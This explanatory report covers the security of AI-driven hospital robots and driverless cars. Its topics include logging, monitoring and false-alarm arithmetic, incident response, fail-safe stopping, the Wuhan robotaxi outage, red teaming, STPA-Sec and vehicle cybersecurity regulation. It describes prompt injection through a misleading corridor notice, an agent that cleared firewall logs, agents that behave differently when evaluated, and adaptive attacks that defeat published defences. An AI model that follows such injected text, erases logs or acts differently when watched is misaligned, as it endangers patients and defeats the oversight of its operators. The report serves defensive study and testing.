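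**Federated training** sends the model to the data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own recordings and returns only the changed parameters, which the maker averages:

θ_new = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + n_Kθ_K) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here θ₁ is the first hospital's trained copy, n₁ is the number of recordings it used, and K is the number of hospitals. The recordings stay at the hospitals, but the maker can compare the copy it sent to a hospital with the one it got back, as someone could compare the two averages of nightly trips. The difference may reveal something about that hospital's data.

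Cryptography can hide each hospital's contribution and show the maker only the total, but this also makes a poisoned contribution harder to find. Adding random noise to the updates limits what they reveal about any one recording, but it tends to make the model learn less from rare events, which are the main reason for pooling the data.

None of these methods protects credentials. Mayoral-Vilches found a private key on the G1 in a file that any program on the robot could read. An attacker who copied such a key might be able to impersonate the robot without seeing its recordings. A protected chip reduces that risk by signing messages with the key without releasing it.

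## What should operators monitor, and how should they respond to an attack?

A protected chip stops an intruder from copying a robot's key, but an intruder who controls the robot may still be able to make the chip sign requests. The hospital's servers would then receive valid messages from a registered machine. To notice the intruder, the hospital needs a record of what the robot does and a way to recognise unusual behaviour.

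### What to record

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want operators of agents to log users' prompts, the tools an agent calls, the information it retrieves, and its reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want a record of every change to an identity or permission. For industrial plants, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre add that the AI should have an identity in the logs distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, if a destination was changed through a nurse's account, an investigator can't tell whether the nurse changed it or the language model did while handling her order.

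If the misleading corridor notice appeared again, the hospital robot's log might look like this:

| Time | Actor | Event | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Nurse, badge 417 | Orders blood samples taken to the laboratory | Badge reader |
| 14:05:31 | Perception model | Reads a notice sending robots to Ward 6 | Robot's main computer |
| 14:05:32 | Language model | Asks to change the destination to Ward 6 | Policy decision point |
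| 14:05:32 | Policy decision point | Refuses, because the nurse hasn't confirmed the change | Policy decision point |
| 14:05:40 | Unknown | Robot turns towards Ward 6 at 0.8 m/s | Wheel sensors |

The last entry is worrying because the robot turned even though the policy decision point had refused the change, so a command must have reached the motors by another route. A log of approved commands alone would have made the defence look successful. Robots therefore need to log measured movement as well as decisions.

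An intruder will want to erase such entries. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Either measure would have stopped the patching agent that cleared the firewall logs. On the robot, a separate program can write the entries and quickly copy them to the hospital's server. It can also link them, so that each entry's hash depends on the one before:

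hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code stored with entry n. If someone changes an old entry, every later code changes and no longer matches the server's copy. The links don't stop an intruder from adding new false entries, so the agencies also suggest several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with other logs. In a hospital, door and lift logs can provide a record that the robot doesn't control.

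### Limits, anomalies and drift

Fixed limits are the simplest form of monitoring. The hospital might raise an alarm whenever the robot exceeds 1 metre per second or enters an operating theatre. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre expect operators to start with limits like these and, as they gain experience, add anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour.

A basic anomaly detector measures how far a value is from its average:

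z = (measured value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much the value usually varies. If the trip from the pharmacy to Ward 4 takes 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a 9-minute trip has a z of 6. The delay is worth investigating even if the robot stayed in permitted corridors and below its speed limit.

A detector that keeps updating its average can also miss a gradual attack, because the average shifts along with it. An attacker who lengthened the trip by five seconds a week could reach nine minutes within nine months without any single trip standing out. The hospital should therefore also compare current behaviour with a fixed record from a period it trusts.

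Model drift makes attacks harder to detect, because normal behaviour also changes over time. Repainting the wards can lower a model's accuracy, and so can a poisoned update. The maker can tell the two apart by keeping the old model and a set of old recordings with trusted labels, then testing the old and current models on both old and new recordings. The figures below are illustrative.

| Cause | Old model, old recordings | New model, old recordings | Old model, new recordings | New model, new recordings |
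|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted ward | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Poisoned or faulty update | 99% | 93% | 99% | 93% |
| Backdoor without its trigger | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Repainting makes both models do worse on the new recordings, whereas a bad update makes only the new model do worse, on both sets of recordings. The test can't distinguish poisoning from a labelling mistake, so someone still has to examine the training data. The maker should also check the results for each door, because an average over hundreds of doors would hide an attack on one of them.

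If accuracy drops when nobody has installed an update and the model file's hash is unchanged, the cause is outside the model or was already in it. A drop across a whole ward suggests new paint or lighting, while a drop at one door could be due to a sticker.

### Why are most alarms false?

Suppose a maker has 500 hospital robots in service, and a plan monitor compares each robot's decisions, such as opening a door or changing a route, with its usual behaviour. Each robot makes 1,000 of these decisions a day, and attackers cause five of the fleet's daily 500,000. The monitor catches 99% of the malicious decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

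share of alarms that are real = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + h × f)

Here m is the number of malicious decisions, c the share of them that the monitor catches, h the number of harmless decisions, and f the share of those that it wrongly flags.

(5 × 0.99) ÷ (5 × 0.99 + 499,995 × 0.001) = 4.95 ÷ 504.95 ≈ 1%

The monitor raises about 500 false alarms a day and five real ones because, although it is accurate by most standards, harmless decisions outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 42 hours a day. A hospital with ten of these robots would get ten false alarms a day and a real one about every ten days, so its staff might well stop taking the alarms seriously. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with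 the number of real ones, as well as checking the detector's error rate.

A second signal can help a lot, even if it is less accurate. Suppose a location check uses the building's door and lift records to confirm that the robot is where its order requires it to be, and suppose this check catches 90% of malicious decisions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
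|---|---|---|---|
| Plan monitor alone | 4.95 | 500 | 1% |
| Both flag the decision, with independent errors | 4.46 | 5 | 47% |
| Both flag the decision, but the location check repeats half of the plan monitor's false alarms | 4.46 | 250 | 2% |

The improvement depends almost entirely on the monitors' false alarms being independent, meaning that when a decision is harmless, a flag from the plan monitor doesn't make a flag from the location check more likely. Two monitors that use the same camera or language model will tend to make the same mistakes. Even monitors with separate data can raise false alarms together, for example when building work sends robots on unusual detours. The monitors should also use different credentials, so that an intruder can't silence both with one stolen login.

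The maker can partly test whether the two monitors fail independently by watching them during ordinary operation. Almost all flags are false, so it only has to count how often both monitors raise one at the same time. Independent monitors would do this about five times a day, so a count of 250 a day would show that they share a weakness. But this test can't show whether an attacker could evade both.

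Requiring both flags also means missing more attacks. The plan monitor alone misses one malicious decision about every 20 days, while the combined rule misses one about every two days. If either monitor raises a flag, the hospital could automatically lock the medicine drawer until a nurse taps a badge. If both do, it could send the robot to a parking bay and call a technician. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend automatic restrictions of this kind when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

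Five malicious decisions a day is only an assumption, and real attacks may be much rarer. With five a year, only about one in 400 alarms would be real even under the combined rule. But attacks often come in clusters, so five flags at one door within a minute deserve more attention than five spread across the fleet. Grouping alarms by time and place would help staff spot these clusters, as well as an attacker who sets off false alarms to keep them busy.

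### What to do after a credible alarm

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre tell plant operators to include attacks on AI systems in their incident plans, along with ways to bypass or replace a system that has failed. For the hospital robot, a reasonable plan would have six steps:

1. **Contain the robot.** Staff bring it to a safe state, keep people away and then isolate it from the network. They leave its computer on if possible, because switching it off would erase evidence in memory.
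2. **Decide about the fleet.** If the cause is a notice on a wall, the other robots only need to avoid that corridor. If it is a software update or the maker's cloud, every robot that shares it may be affected. Withdrawing one permission, such as carrying medicines, may be enough while staff investigate.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The hospital cancels the robot's certificate and any staff or maker accounts involved. It then checks that the old credentials no longer work, because some ROS 2 robots could keep using outdated permissions.
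4. **Keep evidence.** Staff copy the logs, model files and sensor recordings before anyone repairs the robot. They also photograph the surroundings, since the main evidence may be a sticker that a cleaner will remove.
5. **Restore a known good version.** This has to date from before the attack, which may mean going back several updates. The robot then returns to low-risk work first, such as carrying linen.
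6. **Report.** The hospital tells the maker, anyone affected and the relevant authorities. Other hospitals may have the same fault without knowing it.

Some of these steps have to overlap. Under the data-flow table suggested earlier, the robot keeps navigation video for only ten minutes, so an alarm should save that video automatically. If staff revoke the robot's credentials while it is in a doorway, they may not be able to move it remotely.

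Restoring software also won't help if the attack came from the robot's surroundings. A robot with a freshly installed model will misread the same sticker, so the hospital has to find out how the attack worked before it puts the robot back in service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the whole system, including people and procedures, not just in the part that failed.

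NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers developers ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which advanced AI agents exceed their instructions, mainly during training and evaluation. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a way for outsiders to report incidents. But they are mainly for organisations that train or test the agents, so a hospital harmed by someone else's agent would still need its own plan.

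### Why isn't stopping always safe?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that an uncertain AI agent stop by default and refer the problem to a person. That default suits office software better than a robot or vehicle, which may be in somebody's way or holding something when it stops.

Consider a driverless car that stops in the lane of an expressway. A driver behind it at 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, takes perhaps 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared:

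22.2 × 1.5 + 22.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 69 metres

If a bend hides the stopped car until an approaching driver is 50 metres away, that driver can't stop in time. It would be safer for the car to pull onto the shoulder, provided it can still detect what is beside it.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath it (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

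A robot arm has a similar problem. If an emergency stop cuts power to an arm without brakes, its load may fall. If the arm locks in place while pressing someone against a wall, it may keep crushing them. The safe response could be to hold still, lower the load slowly or release the pressure, depending on what the arm is touching.

The fail-safe state therefore depends on the situation:

| Machine and situation | Danger of stopping at once | Safer response |
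|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot in a wide corridor | Little, apart from a late delivery | Stop |
| Hospital robot in a fire doorway | The door can't close | Clear the doorway slowly, then stop |
| Robot arm holding a load above a person | The load may fall | Hold it with brakes, then lower it beside the person |
| Car in a fast lane | Another vehicle may hit it | Warn other drivers and move to the shoulder if the way is clear |

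An attack makes the choice harder because the sensors needed for the normally safer response may be unreliable. A car with unreliable cameras might be safer stopping in its lane than driving onto the shoulder. Designers can prepare for this by giving the basic manoeuvre its own sensors, as with the separate safety controller.

### When a hundred cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped in the fast lane, with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported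 that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

Police reported no injuries. Wang writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

Passengers' calls for help didn't always work either. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes one passenger whose screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. He pressed the emergency button, and an employee answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and told him he could leave. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes another passenger who was stuck on an elevated road. The button and the on-screen phone didn't help, and traffic police had to rescue the passenger.

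According to ifeng, the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped them where they were. FintecDaily reports that Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by early September, although service had resumed in some outer districts in August. None of these accounts suggests an attack.

The case still shows what an attacker could achieve by disrupting a shared service. A fleet-wide failure can create hundreds of hazards at once, whereas a driver who falls ill at the wheel creates one (The Next Web, 2026). The failed vehicles also need the same help at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, stopped Waymo cars blocked roads and delayed emergency vehicles, according to Gioino. The city's emergency management director later complained that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves.

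Cars that can reach a safe place without the cloud would reduce this risk. According to ifeng, the final draft of a Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires driving systems to handle lost communications and failed remote assistance locally. China released the standard in August, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

### Who should be able to stop a whole fleet?

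A maker that discovers a poisoned update may need to stop every robot quickly. But anyone who steals access to the stop command can halt deliveries in every hospital at once. If the robots stop whenever they lose contact with the cloud, an attacker could also stop them without the command, by jamming a hospital's wireless network or overloading the maker's servers.

If any one alarm from the plan monitor stopped all 500 robots, false alarms alone would stop the fleet about every two minutes during a 16-hour day. Before stopping the fleet, the maker should therefore look for evidence of a shared cause, such as several robots with the same new software failing in the same way.

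A remote command that stops the whole fleet needs stronger protection than the stop button on one robot, because misusing the button delays only that machine. The maker could require two authorised people to sign the command, make it expire after a few minutes and limit it to one hospital or software version where possible. Restarting the fleet should need the same approval, since an attacker who can cancel a stop could put compromised robots back in the corridors.

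These checks take time. A robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel 60 metres in the minute it might take to find a second person, so its safety controller still has to prevent collisions. Waiting is reasonable when the controller is working and the threat is a wrong delivery. If the update has disabled collision detection, one authorised person should be able to stop the affected robots immediately, and a second person should review the decision afterwards.

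The command should tell the robots to reach a safe state and let each one determine how. One robot can stop where it is, another can move clear of a fire door first, and a third can wait for the lift to open. A robot that loses contact with the cloud can follow the same routine: finish moving clear of any doorway, continue slowly to the nearest free bay and wait there for staff.

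## How can anyone tell whether the controls work?

A manufacturer can write a good rule for stopping its fleet and still find out during an attack that the robots don't follow it. The agencies recommend checking for such failures in stages, starting on paper and ending with a few machines in actual use.

### From a threat model to a few working robots

The first stage is threat modelling, in which a team lists a system's parts and connections and works out what an attacker could do at each one. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) does this for a robot run by a language model. The threats it identifies include a program that passes the model's plans to the robot without checking the speeds in them, and an attacker who alters the robot's status messages so that the planner loses track of what the robot is doing.

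The next method is red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. On the hospital robot, one tester might have only what a visitor has, such as a voice and a printed sheet, while another starts with a technician's login. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where an attack can't do real damage. They also suggest getting several answers from the model for each request, because it may refuse once and comply the next time. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so some tests should look like an ordinary working day.

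For industrial plants, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommend that operators first use equipment built for testing, where they can quickly repeat rough trials. Operators should then test on more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, which connects a machine's real computers to simulated surroundings. They should test in production only after that. The last step is the gradual rollout the agencies recommend for agents, and operators should withdraw access if something goes wrong.

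| Stage for the hospital robot | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong plans across thousands of scenes | Real lighting, worn brakes, network delays |
| Real computers, simulated corridor | Slow checks, a safety controller that reacts too late | How a real camera sees a printed notice |
| Whole robot in a closed corridor | Braking, sensor errors, staff reactions | Crowds and unusual events |
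| Two robots carrying linen on one ward | Everyday failures and false alarms | Attacks that nobody attempts during the trial |

Much of the published work on attacks and defences relies mainly on simulation, according to the robot security survey by Liu and colleagues. For dangerous tests on real robots, they recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. *BadWAM* (2026) tested its attack, which searches for movements that make a robot fail its task, only in simulation because the consequences on a real robot couldn't be limited in advance. Testing the worst attacks on a real robot therefore requires a stop mechanism that those attacks can't defeat.

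### A short STPA-Sec analysis of the delivery robot

The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with the losses the hospital must prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) describes the method, which focuses on the system structure an attacker could exploit rather than on the attacker.

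Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out four steps in the *STPA Handbook*: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe commands, and explain how each could happen. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. STPA-Sec uses the same steps, with the term "vulnerability" in place of "hazard".

Suppose a hospital robot's medicine drawer opens for any nurse's badge once the robot calculates that it has reached the right ward. If the network fails, any staff badge opens the drawer, so that staff can still get the medicines.

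- **Loss:** a patient comes to harm because medicine is missing or reaches the wrong person.
- **Hazard:** the delivery system leaves medicines within reach of someone who isn't authorised to take them.
- **Control structure:** the nurse orders, the pharmacist approves, the robot's computer commands the lock, and the badge reader and position estimate report back.
- **Unsafe command:** the computer unlocks the drawer for someone who isn't authorised to take this delivery.

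Several scenarios could lead to this command or produce the same hazard in another way.

| Scenario | Why it happens | Control it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps two ward signs, and a nurse on the wrong ward opens the drawer | The robot reads the sign correctly, but the sign is false | Accept only the badges named in the order |
| A former nurse's badge still works | The hospital updates its staff list once a month, as planned | Cancel badges on the day staff leave |
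| An attacker jams the network and uses a stolen porter's badge | The robot correctly switches to its offline rule | Store the order on the robot and apply the same badge check offline |
| The computer sends the command to lock, but a box keeps the drawer open | The computer assumes that the drawer obeyed | Add a sensor, and don't let the robot leave until the drawer is shut |

A list of component flaws could easily miss the jamming scenario, because each part would pass its own test. The hospital has planned for network failure, the badge reader works, and the offline rule does what its designer intended. The team has to trace the unlock command backwards to notice that anyone who can jam the network can trigger the weaker offline rule.

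Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

They report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Leveson is one of the method's leading developers, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The method also depends on the team's imagination, and it can overlook losses that don't begin with a command, such as a camera leaking video of a ward. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) proposes tracing data as well to address the method's limitations,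 and demonstrates this on a digital car key.

### What do zero successful attacks prove?

Suppose testers attack the robot 300 times and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

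(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 92 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true success rate of attacks were above 1%, 300 trials without a success would happen less than one time in 20. But this bound applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried. Testing 300 printed notices doesn't measure how well the controls resist lasers, and repeating one notice 300 times in one corridor is closer to a single test.

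An attack that works only 1% of the time is still likely to succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. Halving the rate to 0.5% only lowers that to 78%. If the robot instead stops taking orders from someone after five refusals, the chance falls to about 5%, even at the 1% rate. The hospital should limit the number of attempts as well as the success rate, although an attacker can get around a lockout by sending other people.

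*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers to practise on, for checks placed around language models that control robot arms. A separate model scores the task, each proposed action, and each moment when the arm is about to open its gripper or pour something. If the score is too low, the check blocks the action and the planner must find another. The planner and the checks also share a written safety policy. The team counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

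In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 31 of 276 runs without these measures and in none with them. For zero in 276, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.1%. But the runs were 92 tasks repeated three times, so 3.2% is a more cautious bound. On a physical arm, the same model caused harm in two of 13 runs without the measures and none of 13 with them. If the measures had no effect and the two harmful runs fell at random among the 26, both would be in the group without the measures about a quarter of the time.

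The physical tests give stronger evidence across models. Four of the five models tested on the arm together went from 12 harmful runs out of 52 to none once the measures were in place, which is unlikely to be luck. The fifth, Grok 4.7, still caused harm in five of its 13 runs with the measures. The team didn't test the checks and the written policy separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

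Counting trials can be the wrong way to test a control that follows fixed rules. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses the misleading corridor notice, which sends a robot on a safe but unauthorised trip. A signed mission lists the permitted robot, objects, places and times. The software also records where each piece of information came from, and text seen by the camera can't change the destination.

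In 240 attack trials, two language models followed the injected instruction 109 times, and the authorisation check rejected all 109 resulting actions. The formula would give an upper bound of 2.7% on the check's failure rate, but the check makes the same comparison every time, so another hundred similar trials would add little evidence. Most of the remaining risk lies outside that comparison. For example, someone might sign the wrong mission, or the robot might confuse two rooms. Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary, and they haven't yet run the system on a robot or in a full simulator.

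### When the attacker adapts

The formula assumes that the success rate stays the same. A determined attacker studies the defence, changes the attack and tries again, which can turn a rate near zero into a high one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed set of known attacks or automated searches that weren't designed for the specific defence. In the retest, attackers used the results of each attempt to improve their attacks, through automated search or human ingenuity. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another retest, in which attackers bypassed all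 eight defences they tried.

These retests covered language models and software agents, not robots, and Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power. A visitor who has to print each new notice and wait for the robot to pass gets far fewer attempts. But an attacker who buys the same kind of robot can test notices at home and bring only one that works.

In the robot-arm experiment, only 12 of the 92 simulated tasks contained an injected instruction, and the team wrote those instructions in advance. Even without the extra checks, the planners other than the two weakest models followed only one injection. The drop in harm therefore came mostly from better handling of ordinary hazards and plainly harmful orders. An adaptive attacker could also target the checking model, since it receives images from the same cameras. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that misleading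 a model that judges results is a different test from misleading a planner.

A fixed speed limit enforced outside the model is harder to attack through wording, because it doesn't process language. An attacker would have to fool the sensor it relies on or find a harmful action within the limit. A red team should therefore know how each control works and have time to design attacks against it.

### Why wrong answers and harmful movements need separate scores

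As the robot jailbreaks showed, an attack can produce a bad plan without causing a bad movement. Liu and colleagues' survey recommends reporting both:

planning success rate = trials in which the plan serves the attacker ÷ all trials

physical success rate = trials in which the final physical state serves the attacker ÷ all trials

Suppose a red team gets the hospital robot to plan a harmful route in 40 of 100 trials, and the safety controller stops all but two. Reporting only the 40 harmful plans would exaggerate the danger to patients, but leaving them out would hide how heavily the hospital depends on one controller, which might fail if its sensor is dirty.

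Robots often fail to carry out a harmful plan. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes earlier research in which many jailbreaks produced plans that looked harmful but didn't work, because they used nonexistent functions, contained logical errors or required impossible movements. Attacks on autonomous vehicles can also fail to cause harm. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was an early attempt to measure whether fooling an object detector causes effects such as collisions in a complete driving system, and it found that limitations in earlier attacks kept them from reliably causing such effects.

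In an open-loop test, researchers apply the attack to recorded or predicted driving, and the car continues on the same path whatever happens. In a closed-loop test, the car can brake or steer, which changes what it perceives next. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes to test driving software, says that attacks usually succeed less often in closed-loop tests and warns against comparing the two success rates directly.

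*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) used both kinds of test on cars that share sensor data. The researchers first tested false data on recorded drives, then let a simulated car react to it. The attack caused unnecessary braking on nine of 12 roads. When it was used to hide a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane, the car braked late in only four of ten cases, but in the worst of these it was still moving at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. The team's detector caught the attack in all 22 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as about 13%.

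Physical feedback can also make an attack worse, because a small error changes the next camera image and the next decision. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), every simulated attack on the OpenPilot software ended in an accident without separate safety measures active. OpenPilot also crashed in one of the six driving scenarios when there was no attack, so testers need an attack-free run of each scenario for comparison.

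Simulation results sometimes carry over to real robots. In the EnvTrap study, Liu and colleagues ran two vision-language-action models on physical robots with the same instructions as in simulation, with 60 trials for each model in each type of scene. Both models again caused hazards in the trap scenes and almost none in harmless scenes that were equally unusual.

The difference between simulation and physical tests can be larger when a person is nearby. On the physical arm, Zhu and colleagues found that four models never completed either of two tasks close to a person: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. In simulation, two of these models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, rarely declined such tasks. With the safety measures on, each of the four models safely completed the other 11 of the 13 physical tasks. The harm rate on the two tasks near a person was zero because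 the models avoided them, so it is not evidence that the models could do them safely.

A hospital robot that never moves would have a perfect safety record, so useful work needs a separate score. A commercial robot-control service in the same study caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but handled only 28% of them successfully.

### How strong is the evidence behind the guidance?

The agencies' guidance on agents doesn't estimate how much any of its recommendations reduces successful attacks. Outside evidence supports some of them much better than others.

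| Recommended control | Main evidence | Tests on moving machines |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action before it happens | Harm fell for every model that Zhu and colleagues tested | Robot arms, mostly in simulation, with fixed attacks |
| Filter or ignore injected instructions | Strong results against fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers broke most similar defences | Mostly plans made from photographs |
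| Separate identities, least privilege and short-lived credentials | Long experience with ordinary computing | Real robot takeovers show the cost of weak access control, but not how much each measure helps |
| Separated networks and one-way data transfer | Experience in offices and industrial plants | Little direct measurement |
| Agreement between several agents, or trust scores for agents | Mainly expert judgement | The agencies cite none |
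| Stop and ask a person when uncertain | A sensible default for office software | Stopped driverless cars have blocked roads |

Experience with ordinary computing is evidence, even without a controlled trial. If a server has to check that a user may control a particular robot, the attack that worked on DJI's vacuums fails, and establishing that doesn't require 300 trials. A control's effects are harder to predict when the machine is moving. A two-second check may be harmless for a robot arm that needs four minutes to finish a task, but useless for a car.

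The guidance sets priorities only partly. Mayer Brown counts more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. A hospital with one security engineer can't carry them all out at once, and the lists present trust scores for agents as prominently as limits on what an agent may access. However, an appendix lists measures that organisations need before they introduce agents, including least privilege, short-lived credentials and tested incident plans. Mayer Brown describes these practices as relatively mature.

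The agencies explain why a firmer ranking would be difficult, though they don't answer the complaint directly. Methods for evaluating agents are still developing, can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say this can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until practice matures, they advise organisations to favour resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre add that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems rather than industrial plants.

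That is a good reason not to rank controls by measured effect, but the agencies could still have ranked them by cost or by the number of attacks each would block. A hospital can rank controls this way for its own robots, because STPA links every scenario to a loss. In the drawer example, storing an order on the robot that names the permitted badges would deal with both the swapped signs and the jammed network. The hospital could reasonably do that before spending anything on trust scores.

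## Which recommendations are binding for road vehicles and robots?

The agencies can recommend, but not require, a badge check on the robot's medicine drawer. Legal duties come mainly from product law, and most fall on manufacturers rather than on the hospitals and taxi companies that run the machines. Carmakers in much of the world already need a security certificate to sell a new model. Robot makers have fewer duties so far, but three EU laws add more between 2026 and 2028. The United States has blocked most new foreign-made mobile robots without setting security requirements for American-made ones.

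### Road vehicles: a certified way of managing security

In many countries, a carmaker can sell a new model only after an approval authority has checked it against UN vehicle regulations. One of these, Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity. GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules, counted 58 parties applying it in June 2023. The EU has required it for new models since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

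UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities for finding and treating risks. The system must cover a vehicle model's development, its production and the period after production until the last vehicle leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

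The manufacturer then needs approval for each vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's parts, their interactions and their links to outside systems. It must also protect against the risks it finds and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any threat on the regulation's list.

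Several of the agencies' recommendations are therefore compulsory for cars. Manufacturers must continually monitor vehicles on the road, manage risks from suppliers, and keep logs that help investigators reconstruct an attack. But they can choose their own methods, and they only have to deal with a new threat within a "reasonable timeframe".

Most carmakers base the risk assessment on ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard that Regulation 155 doesn't require. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, describe how each attack would unfold, and rate the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then rate each attack's feasibility, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. They combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

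The laser attack that hid a pedestrian from a car's lidar would score high for harm but low for feasibility, because it needed expensive equipment and a clear view of the sensor. An attacker with a stolen fleet login could hurt as many people with much less effort. A carmaker can reasonably address the risk of stolen logins first, but it has to raise the laser attack's feasibility score if the equipment gets cheaper.

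### Control of software updates

Regulation 156 requires a second certificate, covering how the manufacturer manages software updates. The manufacturer has to know which software each vehicle runs, protect updates from tampering, inform the vehicle's user about updates, and make sure a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. If an update affects something the authority approved, such as the brakes, the manufacturer may have to contact the authority again before releasing it.

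According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the regulation covers agricultural vehicles as well as cars, goods vehicles and trailers. The closest standard to it is ISO 24089. The agency describes both regulations as based on audits, unlike conventional vehicle rules. An auditor examines how a company makes and releases updates rather than inspecting every update.

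A retrained perception model for a driverless taxi is also a software update. Regulation 156 should stop an outsider from replacing the model file on its way to the car. It gives much less protection against poisoned training data, because the manufacturer itself would sign and send the resulting model.

Both regulations are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a proposal to require the same authority to issue a company's certificates and approve its vehicles, so one country's authority couldn't rely on a certificate from another's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on vehicle cybersecurity also had amendments on the remote operation of automated vehicles on its agenda in September 2026. Regulation 155 may therefore soon be more specific about remote access, one of the most powerful permissions a robotaxi company grants.

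### The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for cars that operate without a human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the two main requirements. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

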